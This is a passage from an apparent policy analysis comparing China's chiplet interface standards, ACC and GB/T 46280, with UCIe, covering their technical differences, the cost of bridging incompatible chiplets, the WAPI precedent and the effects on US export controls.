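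The news reached the English-language trade press in March. DIGITIMES reported that the league had worked with Chinese system integrators, circuit designers and packaging companies, and quoted a statement by the institute. The text on the vendor's website makes the same points in similar words, so it probably comes from the institute or the league. It is also the fullest account of what ACC contains. eeNews Analog complained in *China forms its own chiplet standard amid isolation* (2023) that the Chinese report of the launch gave no details of the standard.

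ACC's sponsors based the standard on what Chinese suppliers could make. Factories in China would struggle to produce large volumes of chips at 14 nanometres or below, and the country's advanced packaging still trailed the best abroad. Ordinary packaging was mature, though it depended on imported substrate material. The sponsors also estimated that advanced packaging could account for 60–70% or more of a chip's total cost. They therefore chose a serial link of 32 gigabits a second or faster that would run on domestic packages.

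The choice adds delay. ACC still suits AI accelerators because software can often predict which data a calculation will need and fetch them early. It suits general-purpose processors less well if their cores exchange data unpredictably, since a core may have to sit idle until the data arrive.

The sponsors said that ACC and UCIe were compatible at 32 gigabits a second, because that was UCIe's maximum speed at the time and ACC's minimum. This claim is weak because two links with the same speed can still differ in the number of wires, the way they time signals and the position of their contacts. UCIe 3.0 added rates of 48 and 64 billion transfers a second in August 2025, so speed no longer separates the two standards.

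UCIe does not require expensive packaging, contrary to what the statement suggests. It has a version for ordinary packages as well as one for advanced packages. The case for ACC depended more on whether it could work better with Chinese substrates than the cheaper, ordinary-package version of UCIe, and the sponsors published no measurements on that.

ACC began as the league's own document. In 2023 its sponsors were applying for related group and industry standards, and they promised low licence fees and said member companies would have products soon. Polar Bear Tech, a chiplet company founded by a Tsinghua professor, is a likely user because the Xi'an institute incubated it, according to ISES's conference programme *Focusing on the Collaboration and Leverage between UCIe and China Chiplet Standards* (2025). Packaging companies such as Huatian already had chiplet work in mass production in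 2023, but eeNews Analog did not link any of it to ACC.

### T/CESA 1248-2023

T/CESA 1248-2023, whose title translates roughly as *Technical Requirements for Chiplet Interface Bus*, is a group standard issued in 2023 by the China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA). It is usually credited to the China Computer Interconnect Technology Alliance (CCITA). The exact date of issue and the list of drafters are uncertain.

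The credit is plausible given the background of CCITA's secretary-general, Hao Qinfen. He is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, where he directs the interconnect laboratory. He has designed processors and the chips that keep data consistent between them. He also chairs an IEEE working group that is writing a standard for "a data bus used by chiplet interfaces", which is close to the title of the Chinese document.

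No product is clearly known to use T/CESA 1248-2023. As a group standard it has less official weight than a national one, but any company may adopt it, and CESA continues to start projects in the same field. CESA's *Third Batch of Group Standard Projects for 2025* (2025) includes a standard for chiplets that link AI accelerators to one another. China Mobile's research institute leads the drafting, with Kiwimoore (a Chinese member of UCIe), Inspur and ZTE. The same list includes a project on memory devices that use CXL, so CESA's members are evidently willing to build on foreign protocols when those suit them.

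### GB/T 46280

GB/T 46280-2025, *Specification for Chiplet Interconnection Interface*, has much stronger official backing. The prefix GB/T marks a voluntary national standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration issued the specification on 19 August 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026.

The Zhongguancun High-Performance Chip Interconnection Technology Alliance (HiPi Alliance) led the drafting of the standards under the national committee for integrated-circuit standards, according to *HiPi Forum Unveils Milestone Chiplet Interconnection Standards*, an article from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. The alliance held a launch event in Beijing on 20 December 2025, where officials from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave opening remarks.

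Part 1 contains the general principles, including the definitions and overall architecture that the other parts rely on. It divides the physical layer into a logical sublayer, which arranges the data, and an electrical sublayer, which sends the signals. As in UCIe, a protocol layer and a link layer sit above the physical layer.

Part 2 covers the protocol layer. Code of China's *GB/T 46280.2-2025 Specification for chiplet interconnection interface* (2025), a draft English translation, shows that the standard defines a general packet format and then has separate chapters for AXI, HAI and custom protocols that designers supply. AXI is a protocol from the British company Arm that designers widely use to connect blocks within a chip, and HAI is a high-bandwidth interface for reaching memory. A final chapter covers configuring the protocols.

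Arm's CHI protocol, PCIe and CXL appear in the list of abbreviations, but none has its own chapter. A designer who wants to use them between two GB/T chiplets would probably need the general packet format or the chapter on custom protocols. UCIe has almost the opposite priorities, with PCIe and CXL built in. Arm says its version of CHI for links between chips can run over UCIe's streaming option. It has also promised an open version of AXI for the same purpose.

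Part 3 covers the link layer, which cuts packets into fixed units called flits and, like UCIe's link layer, adds a checksum. It can also use error-correcting codes, which let the receiver repair small errors without needing the data resent. The layer also manages low-power states and can bind several channels into one faster link, according to Code of China's *GB/T 46280.3-2025* (2025).

This part also defines the link layer's two interfaces. The protocol adapter interface (PAIF) appears to connect it to the protocol layer above, and the chiplet PHY interface (CPIF) to the physical layer below. UCIe has a similar pair, FDI and RDI. Because these interfaces are standardised, a company can buy its link layer from one supplier and its physical layer from another.

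To read data held by a neighbouring die, a processor die puts the address on one of AXI's two read channels (AXI has three more for writing). The protocol layer puts the request into a packet, perhaps with other requests, and passes it to the link layer through the PAIF. The link layer cuts the packet into flits, protects them with a checksum and passes them through the CPIF to the physical layer, which spreads the bits over the wires. The neighbouring die reverses these steps and sends the data back in the same way.

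Part 4 describes the physical layer for 2D packages, where dies sit side by side on an ordinary substrate. The logical sublayer arranges wires into groups. Code of China's *GB/T 46280.4-2025* (2025) translates these groups as "lanes", which is confusing because a lane in UCIe is a single wire. By default, each wire in a group carries a block of eight bits at a time, starting with the least significant bit. The standard also allows a block of ten bits for high-bandwidth access.

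Two optional functions make the link more reliable. A designer can add a spare wire to each group. If a wire fails, its signal and all those between it and the spare shift one wire along, so that the last signal uses the spare. A designer can also scramble the data by combining them with a pseudo-random sequence, so that fewer wires switch in the same direction at once. Simultaneous switching causes interference and disturbs the power supply. Both dies must use the same sequence, or the receiver cannot recover the data.

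The rest of Part 4 covers start-up and training, electrical requirements, the physical layout of the interface and a sideband channel. An appendix gives two example contact maps, but it is labelled "informative", which in a standard means that nobody has to follow it. Unless the main text restricts the layout enough, two companies could perhaps both comply with Part 4 and still have contacts that don't line up.

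Part 5 is the counterpart for 2.5D packages, in which dies sit side by side on a layer with much finer wiring than an ordinary substrate. Chinese companies need the more advanced packaging techniques to use it. The series has no part for stacked dies, which UCIe has covered since version 2.0. At the launch, Wu Huaqiang, a vice president of Tsinghua University, called stacking a key trend for high-performance chips. He also described the alliance's plans for standards on testing, design and materials, some of which it hopes to turn into national standards.

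### The figures for UCIe, and the gaps for GB/T 46280

Code of China's free previews of Parts 2 to 4 give no figures for speed, contact spacing, reach, error rate or energy. The table therefore has more detail on UCIe. The UCIe 3.0 figures come from the UCIe Consortium, and the UCIe 4.0 figures come from Peddie (2026), *UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets*. GT/s means billions of transfers a second on each wire, and each transfer in UCIe is one bit.

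| | ACC 1.0 | GB/T 46280 | UCIe 3.0, standard package | UCIe 3.0, advanced package | UCIe 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data rate | 32 Gbit/s or more | | 4–64 GT/s | 4–64 GT/s | includes 64 GT/s |
| Data wires per block | | 38 in a 2D example | 16 | 64 | |
| Contact spacing | | | 100–130 µm | 25–55 µm | |
| Reach | | | under 25 mm | under 2 mm | under about 5 mm for the low-power option |
| Bit error rate | | | 10⁻¹⁵ at 48 GT/s, 10⁻¹² at 64 GT/s | 10⁻¹⁵ at 48 GT/s, 10⁻¹² at 64 GT/s | |
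| Energy per bit (target) | | | 0.5 pJ up to 16 GT/s, 0.75 pJ from 32 GT/s | 0.25 pJ up to 12 GT/s, rising to 0.5 pJ from 48 GT/s | 30–80% less link power at 64 GT/s with the low-power option |

UCIe 4.0 is backward compatible, so many of the figures for version 3.0 probably still apply to it.

These links send so many bits that even tiny error rates matter. At 64 GT/s, a block of 16 wires sends about a trillion bits a second, so an error rate of 10⁻¹² means roughly one wrong bit every second. At 48 GT/s and 10⁻¹⁵, the same block would have an error about every 22 minutes. This is why both UCIe and GB/T 46280 include checksums and retransmission. A higher error rate in the Chinese standard would be tolerable if its error correction worked well, so the error rate alone would not show which link was better.

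Energy matters more at the speeds that AI chips need. A link that carries 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits) a second uses 6 watts at 0.75 picojoules a bit, and 4 watts at UCIe 3.0's target for the fastest links in advanced packages.

The low-power option in version 4.0 could reduce this a lot, but it has strict conditions. According to Peddie, the two dies should come from similar process generations, share voltage supplies and sit within about 5 millimetres of each other. A Chinese die made on an older process might therefore not qualify if its neighbour came from a leading foreign factory.

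The other big addition in version 4.0 is UCIe.mem, which links a processor to a separate die that controls the memory. This die can manage HBM or other types of memory, so a designer can add capacity without redesigning the processor. The consortium reports that up to 240 of every 256 bytes the link carries (93.75%) are useful data, and that bandwidth is about 2.5 terabytes a second per millimetre of die edge. This matches 93.75% of version 3.0's figure of 2,634 gigabytes a second per millimetre for advanced packages at 64 GT/s.

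China's national standard included its own memory protocol, HAI, 15 months before UCIe.mem appeared. The drafters of both standards evidently thought general-purpose protocols did not handle memory access well enough. The two protocols may differ in speed and in exactly what they do.

### Connecting a GB/T chiplet to a UCIe chiplet

Both standards divide the work into the same layers, use flits and checksums, and have a sideband. Both lists of abbreviations include NRZ, a simple signalling method in which each pulse stands for one bit. These similarities make it easier to translate between the standards, but two dies need a much closer match to connect directly.

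The grouping of wires is one obstacle. In the example in Part 4, a group of 38 wires sends 304 bits in each round of eight-bit blocks, while a 16-wire UCIe block sends 128 bits in the same number of transfers. Even if someone connected 16 of the Chinese wires to the UCIe die, the two dies would arrange the bits of a message differently. The 38-wire group is only an example, but UCIe has no block of that width.

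To exchange data, the dies would also have to recognise each other's start-up messages, and their contacts would have to line up. GB/T 46280 does not seem to take its start-up messages or contact layout from UCIe. Parts 2 to 4 each list the other documents a designer must follow, and all of these are parts of the same series. If the drafters had wanted direct compatibility, they could most simply have included the relevant UCIe requirements by reference, as another Chinese standard did in 2026.

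So a direct connection is very unlikely to work unless the designers depart from one of the standards. This judgment would change only if the electrical chapters turned out to reproduce UCIe's physical layer under Chinese names, which is unlikely given how the wires are grouped.

A dual-mode circuit is more promising. A new chiplet would have a physical layer that can follow either standard, with one set of contacts whose functions change with the mode. The US firm Eliyan has set a partial precedent. In an announcement reposted by TechPowerUp, it reported working silicon for a circuit that supports both UCIe and a memory interface, at up to 64 gigabits a second per contact. However, the circuit doesn't support GB/T 46280, and its two interfaces may have more in common than the Chinese and international standards do.

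The designer could also put two separate interfaces on the die. This is simpler to design but takes up more of the die's edge, which is scarce because memory needs it too. With UCIe 3.0 in a standard package at 64 GT/s, each millimetre of edge carries about 370 gigabytes a second. At the same density, a second interface carrying 1 terabyte a second would occupy almost 3 millimetres. That is a real loss of space on a large die, but a company selling in both markets might accept it.

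Neither solution helps with chiplets that already exist. Those would need a bridge die with a UCIe interface on one side and a GB/T interface on the other, which would unpack each message, convert it and send it on. If both chiplets used AXI, the conversion would be fairly simple, since UCIe can carry AXI in its streaming mode. A memory chiplet built for HAI would be harder to connect to a processor that expected UCIe.mem.

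The bridge adds delay and roughly doubles the energy, because every bit has to cross two links. By the earlier figures, a 1-terabyte link that consumed 6 watts would consume about 12, plus the power for the conversion. The extra delay and energy would be a problem for an AI accelerator that constantly exchanges data with its neighbour, but might be acceptable for a slower chiplet that handles security or external connections.

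### What Hao Qinfen and other drafters have said

Hao's IEEE project, P3468, is the closest thing to a Chinese plan for compatibility. IEEE approved it in March 2024. The group is writing a standard for a "super/enhanced PHY", a physical layer with an adapter layer that bridges the differences between existing chiplet standards. The physical layer would also handle the different frequencies and numbers of wires those standards use.

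This is close to a dual-mode circuit that follows a standard of its own. If it worked, a company could design one interface and adapt it to several kinds of neighbouring chiplet. Hao's involvement suggests that he expects several standards to survive and wants them to connect. The project would make little sense if their physical layers already matched. IEEE has not yet approved a standard from the group, and it is unclear from the project's description whether the list of existing standards includes GB/T 46280.

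Hao also moderated a conference panel on "the Collaboration and Leverage between UCIe and China Chiplet Standards", according to ISES. The panellists included Ma Kaisheng, the founder of Polar Bear Tech, and Liu Haopeng of AkroStar, who had worked at HiSilicon and Synopsys. AkroStar is a Chinese member of UCIe that sells interface designs. The panel's title and speakers suggest that people working on Chinese standards see UCIe as something to work with.

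ACC's sponsors made a similar argument in 2023, writing that Chinese chiplet products would eventually have to compete globally and that standards should therefore be tolerant of one another. The launch of GB/T 46280 put more emphasis on self-reliance. Zhang Xin of the chipmaker SMIC called there for manufacturers, designers and service companies to work together on a self-reliant chiplet industry. SESEC's report on the event does not mention UCIe.

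### HiSilicon and the other drafters

SESEC lists the HiPi Alliance, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, HiSilicon and China Mobile's research institute among the organisations that drafted or are implementing GB/T 46280. It says several other Chinese firms sent representatives to the launch. Because SESEC groups drafters and implementers together, it is unclear whether HiSilicon wrote part of the text, plans to build products to it, or both.

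HiSilicon would have had a lot to contribute. Wang and colleagues credit it and TSMC with the first true chiplet product, in about 2014, which used PCIe to connect a main processor and an accelerator in one package. HiSilicon has been on the BIS Entity List since 2019. It can help shape a standard at the HiPi Alliance, where its Chinese colleagues don't need a US exemption to work with it as long as they don't bring US technology into the discussion.

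The alliance and a national committee ran the work on GB/T 46280, so HiSilicon's presence does not make it a Huawei standard. China Mobile's research institute also has its own interests, because China Mobile buys a lot of computing equipment. The technical proposals would show more clearly how much influence Huawei had, but standards committees rarely publish them.

### Which standard Chinese companies use

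The alliance called the December 2025 launch the start of widespread implementation, but SESEC's report on the launch mentions no finished product. A new processor usually takes a couple of years to design and manufacture, so products on sale by late 2026 would most likely come from companies that had worked with the drafts. HiSilicon is an obvious candidate, but Huawei rarely says much about how the dies inside its processors communicate.

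The evidence that Chinese companies use UCIe is clearer. VeriSilicon, a Chinese circuit supplier, offers a ready-made UCIe interface that runs at up to 24 gigabits a second per contact, according to its product page, *UCIe SP*. AkroStar also sells die-to-die designs, which it describes as domestically developed and compliant with the latest protocols.

CCIASC's *Artificial intelligence chips* (2026), a group standard from the China Computer Industry Association, came into force on 6 March 2026, five days after GB/T 46280. It sets out tests for a graphics processor that shares a package with a communication chiplet. The processor sends data to the chiplet, which converts the data into its own packet format and sends them to other accelerator cards.

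The document requires UCIe 2.0 for the link inside the package. It uses the national standard only for terminology, citing Part 1 for definitions such as "interconnection". Testers run the link at each UCIe speed from 4 to 32 GT/s, with 16 wires for a standard package and 64 for an advanced one. They introduce errors to check that the receiver requests the data again, reverse the order of the wires, and make the link fall back to fewer wires. They also put the link to sleep and wake it.

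The drafters include five well-known Chinese chip and equipment companies: H3C, Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and Hygon. None is on the UCIe member list of August 2025, and Biren and Hygon are on the Entity List. As non-members, the five can read the UCIe specification but lack the members' patent promises. Two other drafters, AkroStar and UniVista, are UCIe members.

The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which SESEC lists among the backers of GB/T 46280, also helped draft the UCIe-based test standard. Its involvement in both makes it hard to argue that China has already decided to abandon UCIe. The test standard may use UCIe because chips take time to design, and its drafters probably started from existing UCIe products. A later edition of the test standard that replaced UCIe with Parts 2 to 5 of GB/T 46280 would be a better sign of a change.

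For now, companies have reasons to support UCIe even if they never intend to use a foreign chiplet. They can get ready-made designs and testing tools for it, and their engineers may already know it. GB/T 46280 could catch up if government buyers asked for it or if HiSilicon offered chiplets that others wanted to use. The national standard is voluntary, but companies could find it very hard to avoid if a few large customers insisted on it.

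### Whether UnifiedBus reaches inside the package

UnifiedBus is Huawei's interconnect for joining many processors into one large AI computer. Huawei used it in the CloudMatrix 384, which has 384 of the company's Ascend processors. In September 2025, Huawei announced that it would open the specification of version 2.0 to other companies. UnifiedBus competes mainly with Nvidia's NVLink, which joins processors across a server or a cabinet.

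UnifiedBus therefore does a different job from GB/T 46280 and UCIe. In Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, two compute dies exchange data over a separate link inside the package, while UnifiedBus connects the package to the rest of the system. As a physical link, UnifiedBus does not appear to replace a die-to-die interface.

UnifiedBus messages could still travel inside a package. A designer might put the UnifiedBus circuits on a communication chiplet and connect it to the compute die through GB/T 46280, using the standard's chapter on custom protocols. The compute die could then send UnifiedBus messages to the chiplet, which would pass them out of the package. UCIe's streaming mode could also carry the messages between the two dies.

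This arrangement would let Huawei keep the communication chiplet and change the compute die when a better manufacturing process became available. It would also let other Chinese processor designers join a Huawei system without putting all of Huawei's circuits on their own die. Their dies would need the same die-to-die interface as the chiplet, so Huawei's choice between GB/T 46280 and UCIe could influence the market more than the text of either standard.

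## Whether separate standards would help or hinder export controls

Separate standards would probably neither help nor hinder export controls much. They would make it slightly harder to build a diverted foreign chiplet into a Chinese accelerator, and they would give Chinese suppliers of interface designs a somewhat safer market. Analysts have written a lot about chiplets and export controls but very little about this question, so the answer rests mostly on engineering, some arithmetic and one earlier dispute over a Chinese wireless security standard.

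### Diverting a foreign chiplet

Export controls often fail because an unlisted company buys a part and passes it to a listed firm. If the part is a UCIe chiplet and the listed firm's own dies use GB/T 46280, those dies cannot exchange data with the chiplet. This incompatibility hinders the firm even if BIS does not know who the real buyer is.

The closest published argument comes from the journalist Junko Yoshida and an analyst at the research firm Yole, who wrote that mixing chiplets from different foundries is helping China develop AI processors. If so, preventing such mixing should hurt China, but only if some of the dies are foreign. *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, a column by William Reinsch at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the example of Yangtze Memory, which used advanced packaging to make a leading memory chip. A company that joins its own dies, or buys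 them all in China, doesn't need a standard shared with foreign companies.

A Chinese company can also design a die and order it from a foreign foundry. According to Taiwan News, this is apparently how a TSMC-made chip ordered by the Chinese firm Sophgo ended up in a Huawei processor. Separate standards would not stop this, because the customer chooses the interface when it designs the die, and the foundry makes whatever design it receives. At most, the customer would have to adapt a GB/T interface to the foundry's process, which takes time but is ordinary engineering work.

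The argument is stronger for off-the-shelf parts, but the best-documented example does not fit it. Huawei's Ascend 910B used Samsung HBM, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the December 2024 US chip controls. HBM connects through JEDEC's interface, which Wang and colleagues had advised China to adopt instead of writing its own. A separate Chinese standard for links between processors would not have affected that connection.

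Rhodium Group pointed out that no Chinese company could make that generation of HBM at the time. An incompatible memory interface would have left Huawei with no suitable memory, so it had a strong reason to stay compatible. This weakens the argument more generally, because China decides how far its standards differ from foreign ones and is least likely to choose incompatibility for the parts it still needs to import.

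The remaining case is chiplets such as ready-made compute dies, if companies begin to sell them openly. Most chiplets today go into products from the company that designed them. Ian Cutress, an analyst quoted by Design & Reuse, calls the technology "incredibly complex" and more expensive than older alternatives. There does not seem to be a public case of anyone diverting an off-the-shelf UCIe compute die to a listed firm, so this part of the argument concerns a future risk.

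### What a bridge die would cost

A firm with a mismatched chiplet could put a bridge die between it and its neighbour, at the cost of a second link. The extra power is the number of bits per second multiplied by the energy per bit. For 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits) a second at 0.5 picojoules a bit:

8 × 10¹² bits/s × 0.5 × 10⁻¹² J/bit = 4 watts

The energy figure is realistic for a very good link. It matches UCIe 3.0's target for its fastest links in advanced packages. EE Times' *Eliyan Breaks Chiplet Memory Wall With Standard Packaging* (2024) reports that the chief executive of Eliyan, the US interface designer, claimed a slightly lower figure for a link in an ordinary package.

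Four watts is 1% of a 400-watt accelerator's power, and it is enough to bridge a fairly fast connection. In 2022, Nvidia cut the link between its processors from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second for the versions it sold in China, according to the Congressional Research Service. Bridging even the full 600 gigabytes a second would add only 2.4 watts. But if a designer split one large processor into two dies that exchanged 10 terabytes a second, the bridge would add 40 watts, and most designers would look for another solution.

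The delay is also small for many purposes. *Chiplets on Wheels* (2024), a review of chiplets for self-driving cars, gives UCIe's latency as under 2 nanoseconds for sending and receiving, compared with about 20 for PCIe. Converting between protocols would probably take longer than the extra link. If the bridge ran at 1 gigahertz and needed ten clock cycles to unpack, check and repack a message, it would add 10 nanoseconds, for a total of about 12. A processor commonly waits around 100 nanoseconds for data from main memory. The added delay would hardly affect software that fetches data in advance, but it would noticeably slow processor cores that constantly check each other's copies of data.

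The bridge would need little silicon. EE Times reports that Eliyan's link carries 4.55 terabits a second per millimetre, so each side of the bridge would need about 1.8 millimetres of edge to carry 1 terabyte a second. Eliyan's circuit is for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which a listed Chinese firm could not easily use, but each side would still need less than 3 millimetres at UCIe 3.0's density for ordinary packages. A die of 10 square millimetres might be big enough, and 99% of such dies would be good at the defect rate assumed earlier for large processors.

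Design is probably the largest expense in building a bridge between UCIe and GB/T 46280, though no public cost estimate exists. If the design cost $20 million, it would add $2,000 to each accelerator for a firm making 10,000 of them, but only $40 for a firm making 500,000. The obstacle would therefore be much more serious for a start-up than for Huawei, the firm that US officials worry about most.

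Eliyan has already proposed a similar product, NuGear, a small conversion die that sits between other dies. All About Circuits describes versions for side-by-side and stacked packages. According to TechInsights' *Eliyan Doubles UCIe Bandwidth*, NuGear is meant to connect more HBM to a processor. It doesn't translate between UCIe and the Chinese standard, but it suggests that designers will accept an extra die if they gain enough from it.

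The 4 watts cover only the second link, not the conversion circuits or the memory that holds waiting messages. If the link carried 1 terabyte a second in each direction, the figure would be 8 watts, and a bridge made on an older Chinese process would probably use more.

Packaging could be harder than power. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) notes that UCIe does not specify the packaging technology that connects the dies, and that designers still have to match the spacing of the contacts. The two sides of a bridge might need different spacings. The firm would also need the foreign chiplet's exact contact layout and a supply of bare, tested dies, which are harder to buy quietly than finished chips.

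UCIe 4.0 could create another problem for a bridge. According to the UCIe Consortium's announcement, it adds trusted reporting by chiplets, protected management messages and coordinated resets, which a bridge would have to relay or imitate. If the foreign chiplet would not work without a valid response from an approved neighbour, the bridge might fail however little power it used. But the security feature would then be stopping the diversion, and a manufacturer could add such a feature without a split in standards.

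On these figures, a bridge looks worthwhile for a powerful compute die that China cannot make. It makes little sense for simple chiplets, but Chinese firms can usually make those themselves.

### A smaller pool of parts

Separate standards could also make Chinese chips more expensive. Das Sharma lists the savings a shared interface should bring, including reuse of existing dies and less work moving circuit designs between manufacturing processes. A Chinese company that could only use GB/T chiplets would have fewer to choose from. It would have to design more parts itself or buy from suppliers that spread their costs over fewer customers.

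The economic reasoning is sound, but nobody seems to have measured the effect for chiplets. Separate standards would also be poorly targeted. Huawei already has difficulty buying foreign chiplets because of its Entity List entry, so it would lose little if they became incompatible. The extra cost would fall more on unlisted Chinese companies, such as makers of car electronics, which can still buy foreign chiplets. Foreign chiplet makers would also lose customers and have to spread their design costs over fewer sales.

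The Chinese standards might even save money in some products. If ACC's sponsors were right about the price of advanced packaging, cheap domestic packages could save more than the smaller choice of parts would add to costs.

### A market for Chinese suppliers

The main argument that separate standards would hinder export controls is that they would help China replace US technology. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, distinguish between "designing out" (finding another source for a US technology) and "designing around" (inventing something that makes it unnecessary). A Chinese chiplet standard could encourage both. A company that builds to GB/T 46280 can't use a standard UCIe interface from Synopsys or Cadence, so it pays a Chinese supplier, which then has more money for its next design.

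There is good evidence that Chinese suppliers have grown under the controls. By late 2024, combined sales at China's five largest listed makers of chipmaking equipment had grown at an annual rate of at least 30% for nine quarters in a row, according to Rhodium Group. RUSI's *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’ and the Limits of US Sanctions*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, cites a reported plan by Huawei and 2,000 Chinese companies to reach 70% self-sufficiency across the supply chain by 2028. It is less clear how much of this growth the controls caused, because China had set out to build a complete chip industry as early as 2014.

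None of this growth depended on a separate chiplet standard. GB/T 46280 took effect only in March 2026, and Chinese companies were building to UCIe before then. The standard seems to be more a result of the drive for self-reliance than a cause of it. It could still speed up growth, but that is inference. Whitney and colleagues present their evidence as a warning about export controls and do not mention interface standards in their summary. Their report received funding from Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two equipment makers that could gain from looser controls.

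Switching to a Chinese standard would reduce US leverage less than it might seem. Following UCIe does not by itself make a chip subject to the EAR, since anyone can obtain the specification. BIS has more influence when a Chinese company uses an unpublished interface design from a US supplier, but VeriSilicon and AkroStar already sell Chinese UCIe designs. A listed firm can therefore avoid American interface designs without leaving the international standard.

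Engineers need design software to lay out and check a chip whichever interface they choose, so a GB/T chiplet designed with Cadence's software depends on Cadence as much as a UCIe one does. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS told makers of such software in 2025 that they needed licences to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms. This gave Chinese customers a strong reason to look for domestic tools, regardless of what happened to chiplet standards.

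A separate standard would matter more for the add-ons that check whether a design complies with an interface. US suppliers have had years to develop these for UCIe. For GB/T 46280, Chinese software companies could start level with US suppliers or ahead of them, and a customer that bought the add-on might later buy the rest of that company's software. This is plausible, but there are no sales figures to show it is happening.

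### Influence and the cost of two interfaces

BIS fears that if US engineers are absent, foreign rivals will write standards to suit themselves. With separate chiplet standards, the US would keep its influence over UCIe but have no say over the standard used in a growing number of Chinese chips. That would be a commercial loss, but it is hard to see how it would directly weaken export controls, because American engineers in the UCIe working groups can't write a clause that stops a listed firm from using the published text.

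The loss would matter more if other countries adopted the Chinese standard. In a paper for Carnegie India, *The Geopolitics of the Semiconductor Industry and India’s Place in It*, Bhandari (2023) predicted that if supply chains stop being interoperable, standard-setting will become "the next battleground" for technological dominance. A packaging company in Malaysia or India might then support GB/T chiplets because they were cheap, which would make it easier for its customers to buy more of them.

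US companies that wanted to sell to both markets would have to support two interfaces. This might not be very difficult with a dual-mode circuit, similar to the one Eliyan (2024) advertised for UCIe and two other interfaces. Companies would also have to test each product twice and deal with two sets of patents. Mondaq's *The Chiplet Shift*, a legal article, notes that it is already unclear who is responsible for clearing patents when no single company controls the whole package.

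US firms that did not support both interface standards would lose sales. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that losing market share in China reduces the money US firms have for new technology, so they could eventually lose their lead. But Reinsch judged in his column that the first two years of controls had only a small effect on chipmakers' revenue and a larger effect on toolmakers'. A second interface would affect only products that US firms may still sell to China, and BIS already restricts many of the most profitable AI chips. The extra loss from incompatible standards is therefore probably smaller than the loss from the controls.

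China can also push foreign companies to support its standard. The Congressional Research Service reports that China's competition authority has sometimes approved semiconductor mergers on condition that the companies keep their products interoperable with Chinese ones. If the authority required GB/T support in this way, a US company would bear the cost of two interfaces. Its chiplets would also connect directly to Chinese dies, which would remove the obstacle to diversion, at least for that company's products.

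### WAPI

A similar case arose in 2003, when China tried to replace part of Wi-Fi with its own wireless security standard, WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI). Wi-Fi's security was weak at the time. The account in *WAPI* (Gao, 2008) draws on interviews with seven experts from the Chinese telecoms ministry, a university and companies including Huawei.

The Chinese government published WAPI as a national standard in May 2003. In November it announced that from 1 December all wireless network products made, imported or sold in China had to comply. It treated the encryption method as a state secret and gave it to only eleven Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. A foreign company that wanted to sell in China had to reach a manufacturing agreement with one of the eleven, many of which were its competitors.

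Foreign companies got a grace period until June 2004 and used it to organise against the rule. Broadcom, the largest maker of Wi-Fi chips, said it might leave the market rather than expose its designs, and in April Intel announced it had no plans to sell WAPI chips. Three senior US officials, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, wrote to two Chinese vice premiers to object. China had few domestic alternatives. One Chinese computer maker, Founder, had certified products, but officials told Gao that its base stations were expensive and did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment.

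On 21 April 2004 China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely. In return the United States promised, among other things, to ease restrictions on exports of some high-tech products to China. So the US government agreed to loosen some export controls to keep a common standard, roughly the reverse of using separate standards to strengthen export controls.

China then tried to make WAPI an international standard. The United States refused visas to three of China's five experts, so they could not attend a meeting in Florida in November 2004. China's standards agency accused the US government of conspiring to favour the rival proposal, IEEE's 802.11i. In March 2006, members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) rejected WAPI and approved 802.11i. Gao counts 8 of 30 votes (27%) for WAPI and 24 of 31 (77%) for 802.11i. InformationWeek reported 22% and 86%, perhaps because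 it counted a different group of voters. Some members objected that China had kept the encryption method secret, so they could not check it for back doors.

China still had one way to promote WAPI, its control over which mobile phones could be sold. According to CIO Australia, it approved no phones with Wi-Fi until 2009, and then only those that also supported WAPI. IT World Canada's *China pushes WAPI in mobile phones* reported that Motorola planned a handset with both that year. Broadcom, which had resisted WAPI in 2004, started adding it to its products in November 2009, and by spring 2010 Apple appeared to have an iPhone that supported it.

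The foreign companies had accepted the Chinese standard, but few people used it. *Cell phone puzzle* (Peng, 2010), a report for the state-owned China Daily, quotes a former chief engineer of China Mobile as saying that WAPI was not in wide use even in China. Some consumers had got around the rules by buying smuggled 3G phones, and in one poll 58% of these buyers said that Wi-Fi had attracted them. If shoppers would buy a smuggled phone to get Wi-Fi, a regulatory barrier is unlikely to deter a company that badly needs a compute die.

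### How far the precedent applies

If China made GB/T 46280 a condition of market access, foreign firms would probably respond as they did to WAPI, by complaining and then supporting both standards. Supporting both would cost much more for chiplets, though. WAPI replaced only the security part of Wi-Fi, so a phone could use the same radio for both, and a Motorola engineer told Peng that adding WAPI took only a software update. A software update can't move a chiplet's metal contacts or change the number of wires in its link, so a chiplet maker would have to plan for both standards before manufacturing. It would probably do so only for products with large expected sales in China.

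A new chiplet standard also faces a weaker incumbent than WAPI did. By 2006, more than 200 million devices supported IEEE's 802.11i, and a phone has to work with whatever network its owner finds in an airport or café. Chiplets are joined once, in a packaging factory, and the designer knows in advance which ones will be connected. A Chinese company can therefore adopt GB/T 46280 for one product without persuading the rest of the world to do the same. This makes the Chinese standard more likely to survive than WAPI was, even if few foreign companies support it.

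The US would also find it harder to object to GB/T 46280 than to WAPI, which American officials could call a trade barrier because it was compulsory and secret. GB/T 46280 is voluntary, and foreigners can buy a translation.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that the United States now has less to threaten China with. Intel's and Broadcom's refusal to supply WAPI chips worked because China needed their products and had no substitute. Today BIS stops US companies from selling many of their best AI chips to China, so a threat to withhold them over a chiplet standard would have little effect. Washington could offer to relax export controls in exchange for a common standard, as it did in 2004, but that would mean giving up restrictions on chips to prevent a split in standards that probably does the controls little harm.

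## Whether separate standards would help or hinder the monitoring of chips

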